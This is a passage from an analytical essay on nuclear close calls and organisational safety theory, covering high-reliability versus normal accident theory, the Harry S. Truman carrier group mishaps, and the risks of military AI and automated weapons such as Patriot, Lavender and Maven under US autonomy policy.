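There has been no accidental nuclear war, so researchers study close calls instead. This evidence is subject to Sagan's catch-22, in which a false alarm that was caught can count either for or against the safeguards. Ford observes that people tend to choose the interpretation that suits their views. Defenders of current nuclear forces see proof that the safeguards work, while supporters of disarmament see luck that will run out.

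The formula shows why counting close calls does not settle the matter. Suppose that officers catch n false alarms in T years and miss none. The best estimate of the rate is n/T. If we know nothing else about the safeguards, a standard statistical rule, which Barrett and colleagues also use, puts the chance that the next alarm gets through at 1/(n + 2). The estimated risk per year is then

n / ((n + 2)T)

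The estimated risk is about 0.8 percent a year if there has been one close call in 40 years, 2.1 percent if there have been ten, and 2.5 percent if there have been a hundred. The first few close calls raise the estimate most. Later ones raise it only slightly, because each close call that ends safely is also some evidence that the safeguards work. The rule is crude because it treats all close calls as equally serious and assumes we know equally little about every safeguard.

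*A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) collects 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. If each had a 5 percent chance of doing so, the world had a 5 percent chance of surviving them all. At 1 percent each, the chance of survival was 55 percent, and at one in a million each, survival was almost certain. The world's survival is consistent with all three probabilities, so it is weak evidence about which of the smaller ones is right.

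Details of how a safeguard worked are more useful than a count of accidents. When the B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, its two megaton-range bombs were set to "safe". Yet the forces of the crash started mechanical actions inside them, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014). One bomb came down by parachute. Parker Jones, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia, later wrote that a single low-voltage switch had "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe".

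Michael Krepon writes in *Ghosts in the Machine* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013) that three of the bomb's four safety devices failed, and that the fourth was a type of switch that was itself prone to error. He thinks "divine intervention and plain dumb luck" help explain why no nuclear weapon has exploded by accident. Someone more confident in the weapons could reply that designers install several safeguards because some will fail, and that the last one held.

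Jones's explanation makes that reply less comforting. In *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"*, Bateman reports that Jones found two of the four safety devices were "not effective in the air", so they had stopped providing protection as soon as the bomber took off, long before its wing failed. The third failed as the bomb fell. If each device failed independently one time in a hundred, all four would fail once in a hundred million accidents, but two would both fail once in ten thousand. Jones concluded that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role".

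## The rival view that some organisations grow safer under strain

None of the false alarms and crashes described so far led to a nuclear explosion. One explanation is luck. Another is that some organisations are unusually good at dangerous work and get better at it as the pressure rises. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, looked for such organisations. Their findings became high-reliability theory, which Sagan tested against Perrow's rival theory.

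For alerts, the theory predicts the opposite of what Sagan found. People under pressure would watch one another more closely and let whoever knows most decide, so the old accident pathways would become less dangerous. In the earlier notation, pᵢ′ would fall below pᵢ.

### Fieldwork at sea and in control rooms

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied an electricity grid, air traffic control and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. They followed the carriers Carl Vinson and Enterprise through training and across the Pacific, under four captains, and Roberts watched the first sea trials of a third carrier. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they describe being puzzled that carriers had very few disasters when their working conditions should have made disasters frequent. A carrier launches and lands jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and bombs.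 Many of the crew are about 20 years old, half the officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew changes every forty months.

Part of their explanation was that training never stops. Because people keep leaving, nearly everyone on board is both teaching and learning. Newcomers question old habits, and long-serving petty officers defend the ones that work. Rochlin and colleagues thought a stable, undemanding routine was more dangerous than this constant change, because it makes people complacent. This is one reason to expect a busy organisation to be safer than a quiet one.

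Authority also works differently when the deck is busy. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations people argue and negotiate almost as equals. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must stop all flying if he sees a danger, without asking anyone, and nobody punishes him if he is wrong. La Porte and Paula Consolini reported something similar from air traffic control in 1991. At busy times, other controllers gathered around the busiest colleague to help watch the traffic, and when it eased they went back to their usual roles.

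The best evidence for cross-checking comes from the arresting gear. A landing jet catches a wire connected to an engine below deck, which stops the jet. For each landing, crews set four such engines to match the aircraft's weight. As many as a dozen people listen in, and others repeat the settings at two more places on the ship. By April 1987 aircraft had made 250,000 of these landings on the Enterprise, requiring about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft. Experienced sailors guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in twenty years. Rochlin and colleagues put the rate at about one in a million settings.

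That excellent record shows less about the checks than it seems to. At a rate of one serious error per million settings, any ship would have about a 37 percent chance of making a million settings without one, so the Enterprise may have been no better than the rest of the fleet. The Navy also kept no record of errors corrected in time, so nobody knows how many mistakes the checks caught. That number would be the most direct evidence that they worked.

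The project did answer Perrow's complaint about investigators who study only the sites of accidents. Bourrier, in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, credits it with reviving the study of normal operations.

### When extra eyes help

In a simple model, an organisation could become safer even while everyone in it performs worse, if more people check each decision. If n people check a decision independently and each misses an error with probability m, the chance that they all miss it is mⁿ. In a calm period, two people who each miss 10 percent of errors would together miss 1 percent. In a rush, four tired people who each miss 25 percent would together miss about 0.4 percent.

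This works only if the checkers do not share a source of error. If there is a probability c that they are all looking at the same wrong information, the chance of missing the error is

c + (1 − c)mⁿ

Suppose c is 2 percent in the calm period and 5 percent in the rush. The two rested checkers would miss about 3 percent of errors, and the four tired ones about 5.4 percent. Strain therefore helps if it brings in more people to check, but does harm if it degrades the information they all depend on.

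Bringing in extra people for an alert can also use up the spare capacity that high-reliability theory relies on. Rochlin and colleagues observed that some units on a carrier normally work below capacity so that they can take over if another fails. In the ship's combat centre, several people are "just watching". SAC had a similar reserve, but the full alert of October 1962 used it up.

The Berkeley group observed that some kinds of strain do harm. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's work-up, the training before a deployment, so the crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding ocean exercise. They managed it, partly because the referees adjusted how they judged the results, but the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. When the Enterprise ran onto a rock off San Diego, Rochlin and colleagues suspected that one cause was an exercise that combined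 parts of two usually separate ones. They called the Navy a "can-do" organisation, very reluctant to admit that it is not ready. Their theory is therefore about crews who have had time to practise together.

### The exchange of 1994

In December 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published comments on Sagan's book by La Porte, Rochlin and Perrow, with a reply from Sagan. La Porte objected that Sagan had tested a straw man. He said the Berkeley group had described a few organisations that had performed well for a long time, but had not promised that good organisation would always prevent accidents or that copying these organisations' features would make others safe.

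This defence weakened La Porte and Rochlin's theory. If the features they described do not guarantee safety, an accident at a SAC base cannot refute the theory, but the theory is also no reason to believe that nuclear weapons are safe. They preferred to see the two approaches as complementary, since Perrow asked why systems fail and they asked how some avoid failing for so long.

Perrow thought the disagreement was real because he took the Berkeley view to imply that people who tried hard enough could run even complex, tightly coupled systems with almost no accidents, which his own theory denied. He accepted that some organisations produce far fewer errors than others. In the subtitle of his essay, reprinted in *The limits of safety* (2006), he calls Sagan's book an "enhancement" of his theory, because Sagan had added group interests and people's limited attention to it. Hopkins, in *The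 limits of normal accident theory*, replies that additions of this kind replace the theory instead of expanding it. Hopkins has a point, since the shortcuts at Malmstrom, for instance, are easier to explain by a shortage of guards and a general in a hurry than by interactive complexity.

Sagan did not deny that backups, training and discipline had made the arsenal safer. He maintained that the two theories make different predictions, and he shifted the debate towards politics by asking when an organisation's leaders have an interest in putting safety first.

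The theories are hard to test by counting accidents, because both predict that serious ones will be rare. A better test is to look at what happens to errors while people are under strain. High-reliability theory predicts that somebody close to the danger will notice an error, speak up and be heard. Researchers must say beforehand which organisations the theory covers, because otherwise its defenders can respond to any accident by saying that the organisation was not a reliable one.

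### Reliability and safety

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), specialists in engineering and organisations, were frustrated that there was no agreed way to decide between the two theories. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, they blame loose definitions on both sides.

Perrow sorted whole industries by complexity and coupling, although designs within an industry differ widely. He admitted that he might have judged some systems partly by how often they had accidents, which would make his argument circular. Leveson and colleagues also object that he put nuclear weapons in his most dangerous group even though none has ever detonated by accident. That objection is a little unfair, since bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed repeatedly and two of those crashes scattered plutonium.

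*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) makes a more damaging criticism of the Berkeley group, which is that the systems it studied are loosely coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. If these systems are loosely coupled, Perrow would have predicted their good records. The paper also criticises Roberts's definition, under which an organisation is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. A plant that could fail at any second has 86,400 chances to fail each day, so it would qualify even if it had an accident every day.

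Leveson and colleagues mainly criticise both theories for confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, and a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. Its legs produced a brief signal when they unfolded, which the software registered as a landing, so the software shut down the engines while the craft was still above the surface.

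The distinction between reliability and safety matters for nuclear alerts because practice and discipline make crews more likely to carry out an order, including a mistaken one. The always/never problem requires both qualities, with "always" referring to reliability and "never" to safety. If Sagan's account of Volk Field is right, the danger there came from crews reliably running to their aircraft when the klaxon sounded.

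The sailor who can stop flights is also a special case. Leveson and colleagues point out that his decision can only move operations into a state that is almost always safe. The waiting pilot flies around and tries again. During an alert there may be no equally safe choice, because an officer who holds bombers on the ground could lose them if the warning is real.

They do accept one clear success, the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which keeps submarine hulls watertight. In 45 years the Navy had not lost a submarine in the programme to hull failure. But a flooded submarine is useless in war as well as deadly to its crew, so the programme rarely has to choose between safety and the mission.

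The Berkeley group had watched carriers only in peacetime. Dulac and colleagues looked for statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and war and found none. They cite two incidents to show the effects of combat stress. The first, the grounding of the Enterprise, is a poor example because it happened in an exercise. The second happened in July 1988, when the cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The shootdown also troubled the Berkeley group, and Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, treated it as a "failure of control" in a large military system.

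### The Truman carrier group

A carrier group at war has since provided more direct evidence. The carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts deployed from September 2024 to May 2025, and spent much of that time in the Red Sea fighting the Houthis, a rebel movement in Yemen. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises the Navy's investigations of four mishaps, released in December 2025. The mishaps destroyed or damaged nearly $100 million of equipment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*.

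| Date | Mishap | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | The escorting cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the Truman and narrowly missed another | Too little joint training, weak backup among the cruiser's crew, poor cohesion in the group |
| 12 February 2025 | The Truman collided with a merchant ship near Port Said | The bridge team failed to steer safely past the ship |
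| 28 April 2025 | An F/A-18 and its tractor went overboard as the carrier turned to evade a missile | Brake failure, and poor communication between the bridge and the hangar |
| 6 May 2025 | An arresting wire failed and an F/A-18 was lost | A faulty damper, poor maintenance, too few people and too little training |

The first mishap bears most directly on the theory. The Gettysburg was responsible for the group's air defence, but TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that it had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It had rejoined the group three days earlier and took no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the group had trained together at sea for only two days before moving on to other things, and one official said the group never had the chance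 to find out what did not work and try something else. Rochlin and colleagues had noticed this problem in 1987, when they marvelled that a carrier group could function at all while its ships kept leaving and rejoining it.

Much of the equipment for telling friend from foe was also unreliable. A data link that shares the positions of ships and aircraft had failed for about three hours that evening. The system that identifies friendly aircraft had been breaking down for weeks, and the people on watch did not know it was down. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble.

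Then the Houthis struck back sooner than expected. Commanders sent jets from the attack to hunt drones and missiles, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors. His crew came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed. When two jets approached the carrier, the cruiser's crew labelled them unknown, mistook the first for a cruise missile and shot it down. Both men on board ejected and survived. A second missile, fired at the other jet, passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

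The group's legal officer did notice friendly symbols on what the display had shown as an enemy missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." By then it was probably too late to save the first jet. But the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes, and TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. On a flight deck, a warning from anyone stops the flying, but here the warnings did not reliably reach the person who could act on them.

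This is the danger that c represents in the model above. The cruiser had plenty of people to check the captain's decision, but they shared a faulty picture of the sky. The case also fits well with the approach of Leveson and colleagues, who treat safety as a problem of control, in which accidents happen when the people or machines in charge act on a mistaken model of the situation.

The shootdown was probably not a normal accident by Perrow's own standard, which excluded disasters caused by large, avoidable mistakes. Like Three Mile Island, it involved several small failures at once and a confused crew, but people had known about many of the faults for weeks, and investigators concluded that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented the captain's decision to fire. The loss on 28 April comes closer to being a normal accident. Investigators found that everyone had followed standard procedures,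 but a hard turn to escape a missile coincided with a brake failure.

The May mishap was in the arresting gear, the same equipment that had impressed the Berkeley group. A dozen people listening to the settings can catch a wrong number, but finding a worn damper takes maintenance, which needs time and rested people. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes long shifts, little sleep and a culture of "just get it done". Rochlin and colleagues had worried about much the same attitude in 1987.

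Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess "the total risk accumulated" in the group. The Navy did learn from the shootdown. It spent more than $55 million on correcting its ships' combat software and set up 15 training initiatives. It also found that the fault in identifying friendly aircraft affected many ships besides the Gettysburg. This suggests that the Navy is better at repairing faults than at noticing them, since the fault was already spread across the fleet before the shootdown. Some of the aircrew had so little confidence in the response that an account of the shootdown appeared on social media.

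One deployment cannot show how much strain adds to the accident rate. More than 30 US warships took part in the fighting over two years, and many presumably had the same software fault. Nobody has published an equally detailed study of the ships that made no such mistake, so it is hard to know whether their crews trained more, slept more or were luckier. The collision happened in the Mediterranean, away from the fighting. It came within yards of a compartment where 120 sailors were asleep, according to The Maritime Executive's *USN Reports on Incidents During Truman's Deployment Citing Human Errors*. The original research may not have covered ships like the Gettysburg. *Organizing for Reliability* cautions that the research looked at parts of larger organisations, such as the flight deck, which were not necessarily representative of the whole.

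The Truman group's deployment counts against the idea that strain by itself makes a disciplined military organisation safer. A defender of the theory could answer that the group was not a high-reliability organisation when it entered the Red Sea. That answer would usually be weak, but Rochlin and colleagues had said long before that safe operation depends on enough training time at sea, and the group's troubles support that more limited claim.

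### Practised surges and rare alerts

Perrow's later work moved some way towards the same conclusion. He asked how often an organisation goes through its most dangerous moments. Pilots take off and land all the time, while operators seldom start up or shut down a nuclear plant. On this measure, a nuclear alert differs from a carrier landing about as much as any military operation could, because carrier crews land aircraft routinely and nuclear forces rarely raise their alert level.

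| | Carrier landings in the 1980s | The Gettysburg in December 2024 | A worldwide nuclear alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent practice | 8,000 to 10,000 landings in a deployment | Seven days with the group in 45 | Four known US cases since 1959 |
| Cost of stopping when in doubt | The pilot tries again | A real missile might hit a ship | An attack might destroy the force |
| Spare people | Several watch without a task of their own | Crews in the group were short of sleep | Commanders put reserve crews to work |
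| How soon people learn of a mistake | Usually within seconds | After the missile has gone | Often never, if nothing comes of it |

High-reliability theory is most convincing in the first column, where people repeat the same task, see the result at once and can stop safely. Sagan's view is more convincing in the last column. Some parts of an alert are closer to the first column than others, and October 1962 allows a rough comparison within one crisis. SAC's crews already flew armed bombers every day, and none of the bombers crashed when the alert greatly expanded those flights. The fighter squadrons had never dispersed with nuclear weapons before, and they had several mishaps within days. Perrow and the Berkeley group would both expect a difference in this direction, but SAC's month without a crash is weak evidence because luck could easily explain it.

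Practising alerts until they become routine has a drawback when the weapons are live, because every repetition is another chance for an accident. SAC's crews became very experienced at airborne alert by flying it for years, and they lost bombers at Palomares and Thule on those routine flights.

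## Military AI put into use during crisis or war

Soviet documents that Podvig has studied suggest that in the 1980s planners considered automating part of the nuclear launch decision during a crisis. After a preliminary command from the leadership, a reserve command post could already order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with its superiors. A system called Perimeter could send that order directly to individual silos by firing special missiles. The planners discussed letting the post send the order automatically, perhaps with no person involved. They would have switched this mode on only during a "threatening period" and told the adversary that they had done so.

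The proposal had some logic, because an enemy would have gained less by killing the leaders, and leaders who were sure of retaliation would have had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But all three claims about alerts would have applied to it. It would have left no pause between the signs of an attack and the launch order. It would also have removed a safeguard, because a person can decide that a single explosion was an accident and hold fire, as one of Podvig's sources thought Soviet leaders might have done. And false reports of explosions, together with broken communication lines, could have started a war without anyone deciding to. This could not have happened on ordinary days, when the automatic mode was off.

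Podvig reports that the idea lacked enough support among the leaders and that the system never ran this way. The designers of Soviet nuclear command had earlier aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. They would probably have struggled to show that a mode reserved for a crisis met that standard.

Today's military AI mostly supports smaller decisions, such as which radar track is a missile or which building to strike. But armed forces still have to decide whether a threat justifies giving software more tasks or checking it less.

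### The waiver in US rules on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, sets out US policy on these weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version that took effect on 25 January 2023, counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

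In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive this review. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate rules on testing, so a weapon that skips the review must still go through realistic trials. But the waiver has no fixed end date, so a weapon fielded in an emergency could stay in service after the emergency is over. The nuclear safety rules of 1962, by contrast, tied their exceptions to a DEFCON level, so the exceptions lapsed when the alert ended.

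Some weapons are exempt from the review, mainly systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects rather than people and an operator can stop them. This makes some sense because nobody can approve each shot when dozens of missiles arrive together. But it also means the weapons that leave the least time for human correction can enter service with fewer senior checks.

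The directive's glossary contains a version of the always/never problem. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, not as "never engaging targets".

It is hard to tell how much the waiver has weakened control. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or officials had waived it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the waiver a significant loophole, but if no weapon has to go through the review, it offers little protection even without a waiver. The Congressional Research Service (March 2026) still described both the review and the waiver as current policy.

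Lawmakers have tried to make waivers easier to track. Under a provision summarised by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, the defense secretary must tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, explain the reason and state how long it should last. This would leave a record of a hasty decision, though it would not stop one. In 1962, the missile wing at Malmstrom apparently did not want such a record.

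### A wartime approach without an end date

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a military AI strategy that treats delay as a danger. Its central premise, quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, is that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", according to Air University, an Air Force school. He named testing and evaluation among the barriers.

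The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly. According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, the board can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not statute, so the board might be able to waive even the testing rules that the directive's own waiver leaves in place.

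| Requirement | Can the directive's emergency waiver lift it? | Could the board lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review before development and fielding | Yes | Possibly |
| Testing rules in the directive | No | Possibly |
| Operational tests that federal law requires for major weapon programmes | No | No |
| Compliance with the law of war | No | No |

This is only a possibility. The board's purpose is to speed up the delivery of AI, much of which has nothing to do with weapons, and having the power to waive a test does not mean it will do so.

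On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with a new review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. That is a fair description of its emphasis, but Trump also kept a requirement for rigorous testing and ordered standard test methods and, if Congress funds it, a national test range.

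Five days later a Senate committee finished a draft defence bill that would turn the directive's review into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that operators be able to stop a weapon or take manual control. It would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The lack of such a record has hampered research on alerts, because official reports often left out the most informative close calls.

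The same bill would give the Pentagon's operational test office the new job of checking autonomous weapons, although the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. More tests with fewer testers would probably mean longer waits, which would strengthen the case for waivers. The bill was still unfinished on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong limits.

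Meanwhile, Hegseth announced a command on 30 September to bring military drone operations together, as reported in Vincent (2026), *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Two days later he ordered faster work on weapons against drones. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force, quoted in Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". In November, Hegseth had to issue a corrected copy of the guidance (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many counter-drone weapons are likely to qualify for the directive's exemption for defence against massed attacks.

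These changes resemble an alert in that a perceived threat justifies less time and fewer checks, but they differ in how long they last. SAC returned from DEFCON 2 after about a month, and its commanders could then restore the peacetime rules. A race that lasts "for the foreseeable future" has no clear end at which to restore them, so a temporary exception can become the ordinary rule. However, a slow change of policy gives officials time to write the new rules carefully, and the fighter squadrons of October 1962 did not have that time.

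### Patriot batteries in 2003

Taking an automated weapon to war in a hurry can lead to friendly fire, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed. Patriot is a US air-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar detects and can fire by itself in automatic mode. Within two weeks, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two incidents, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that he thought was about to attack him.

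Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that label were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The ministry also found that the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

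The software mislabeled the aircraft, and the crew, who lacked full data links, had no good way to correct it. The links were missing because of a rushed deployment, not automation. With them, the software might have made the same mistake, but somebody at headquarters might have caught it.

The F/A-18 case depended more directly on the automatic mode. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the 2012 directive, describes it in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado was lost, crews kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired as soon as they were ready, although nobody had ordered them to fire. The precaution and the automatic mode were each reasonable, but together they meant that readying the launchers was enough to fire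 them.

This pathway was new by the test used for the 1962 cases. Without the war, no armed battery would have been searching for missiles over routes full of returning allied aircraft. The pathway would also have been hard to discover in advance. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that the coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties while Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Two losses in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. At that rate, an exercise with 500 flights would have had only about a 2 percent chance of revealing the problem.

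The board found that crews had learned to trust the software, and it recommended giving operators more control. The system was highly automated to handle heavy missile attacks, but the Iraqi attacks were light, so crews took on the danger of automation without facing the kind of attack that most justified it.

### Targeting in Gaza

In Gaza, the main question is how much of the harm came from software and how much from new orders. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Israeli commanders loosened their rules for strikes within hours of the Hamas attack on 7 October 2023. The new rules let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, many more than had normally been acceptable. The military acknowledged the change but said its forces had followed the law.

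In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that officers also relied on a system called Lavender. Six intelligence officers told him that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army knew that about 10 percent of its identifications were wrong, yet some officers spent only about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man.

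The Israeli military denied this, saying it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the records of individual strikes.

Even if both newspaper accounts are right, the looser rules and the software caused different kinds of harm. Civilian deaths that officers expected when they approved a strike were not accidents, and better software would not have prevented them. The new limit would have raised the death toll even if analysts had picked every target by hand. The software produced more names than people could have found in the same time, and some of those names were wrong. If 10 percent of 37,000 identifications were mistaken, about 3,700 people were on the list in error, though not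 all of them were necessarily attacked.

In the earlier notation, the longer list of names raised λ, the number of errors, and the 20-second review raised h, the chance that an error ends in a death. Armies have attacked misidentified people in many wars, so this was mostly an old pathway on a larger scale. The causes are not fully separate, because the longer list of low-ranking suspects and the permission to attack them encouraged each other. Each is of little use to an army without the other.

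### Targeting software in the US military

The main US targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sensors and helps staff find and choose targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a formal programme with long-term funding, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In April it approved a new targeting doctrine that allows for more use of AI in choosing targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and cited in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

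Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language article from a Russian state outlet, adds detail from Western media. Under existing rules, people start an action. The new doctrine reportedly allows a later move to systems in which AI starts it under human control, because of the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress. A Joint Staff spokesperson responded that the revision came from years of study. If so, it was not improvised during a crisis, although the argument for it concerns future emergencies.

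Sputnik also cites earlier reports that US planners used Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model, to select targets in Iran. Sputnik wrongly calls Maven a flight-control platform, which is a reason to treat the details with caution. Even if the reports are accurate, they do not show whether the software caused or prevented any mistaken strikes. To judge that, investigators would need to know which targets the software proposed, which ones staff rejected and what the crews hit.

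Maven may not need a waiver from Directive 3000.09, because the directive treats a system that suggests targets for an operator to choose as semi-autonomous at most, and exempts such systems from the senior review. The CSIS analysts say officials still read the directive as covering drones and munitions, and overlook the software that commands them. They want to extend the definition to any software that can select and engage targets by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a more modest update. A wider definition would bring more software under review if that software began to act without an operator. It would not help much when a system only suggests targets but staff approve nearly all of them within seconds.

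### When automation reduces error

There is a good case for automation under pressure. Crews make more mistakes when they are tired. Software does not get tired, and it can compare far more data than a person can. Trump's memorandum links AI to precise operations that "minimize harm to civilians", but offers no evidence for this. CSIS makes a more concrete argument from Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. A single small attack drone can need a crew of three to six, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so it cannot keep adding crews of that size.

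Ukraine's solution is Delta, a software system that volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map. It now shows where friendly forces are, keeps drones out of one another's way, and helps soldiers tell friend from foe. These functions address the kind of confusion that led the cruiser Gettysburg to shoot down an American jet. Delta also grew gradually through daily use, which is closer to the practice that high-reliability theory recommends than to a sudden alert. But CSIS gives no figures on how many friendly-fire incidents Delta has prevented.

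A lower error rate does not always mean fewer errors, because software can also increase the number of attacks. The expected number of mistakes is

M = Ne

where N is the number of decisions and e is the chance that each is wrong. Suppose that analysts choose ten targets a day and get 8 percent wrong. They make 0.8 mistakes a day. With software they choose 100 and get 4 percent wrong, so they make four. Each decision is twice as reliable, but the number of mistakes rises fivefold. Automation reduces the total only if e falls by a larger factor than N rises.

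The calculation is more favourable to automated defences. A ship's crew does not choose how many missiles are fired at it, so better software can reduce e without increasing N. When Israel used targeting software, however, the list of targets could grow with the capacity to produce it.

Jamming is another reason to automate. Most drones depend on a radio link to an operator, and if the enemy cuts it, they usually crash or drift away. A drone that can find its own target is much harder for either side to stop by cutting the link. Under SAC's positive control, by contrast, a bomber that lost contact turned back unless it had received an order to attack. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended to end it or get more instructions. The weapon cannot get instructions when the link is down, so this safeguard then depends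 on how well engineers have set those limits in advance.

CSIS says nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do the whole job alone, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. But later in the same analysis, it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" and learning from every engagement. The first statement is more careful. CSIS uses the second to argue that the United States should start experimenting in its own exercises now, before a war forces it to. That advice makes sense even for someone worried about accidents, because crews who first use a system in training have time to learn how it fails. But training can also make people trust a system too much, as Patriot crews did, unless the exercises include cases where the software is wrong.

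### Human control as a promise and in practice

The presidents of the United States and China discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

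After a meeting in November 2024, the White House published a narrower commitment, stating that President Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment explains what control requires. A president who has an hour, several sources of information and the option of waiting has much fuller control than an officer with 20 seconds and a list of names.

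*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) examines this problem through the false warnings of a Soviet attack that a faulty chip produced. On 3 June a display at SAC showed two missiles from submarines and, 18 seconds later, 200. The chip was corrupting a message that computers sent constantly to check that the lines were working. Within about two minutes SAC's duty officer had ordered crews to their bombers to start the engines.

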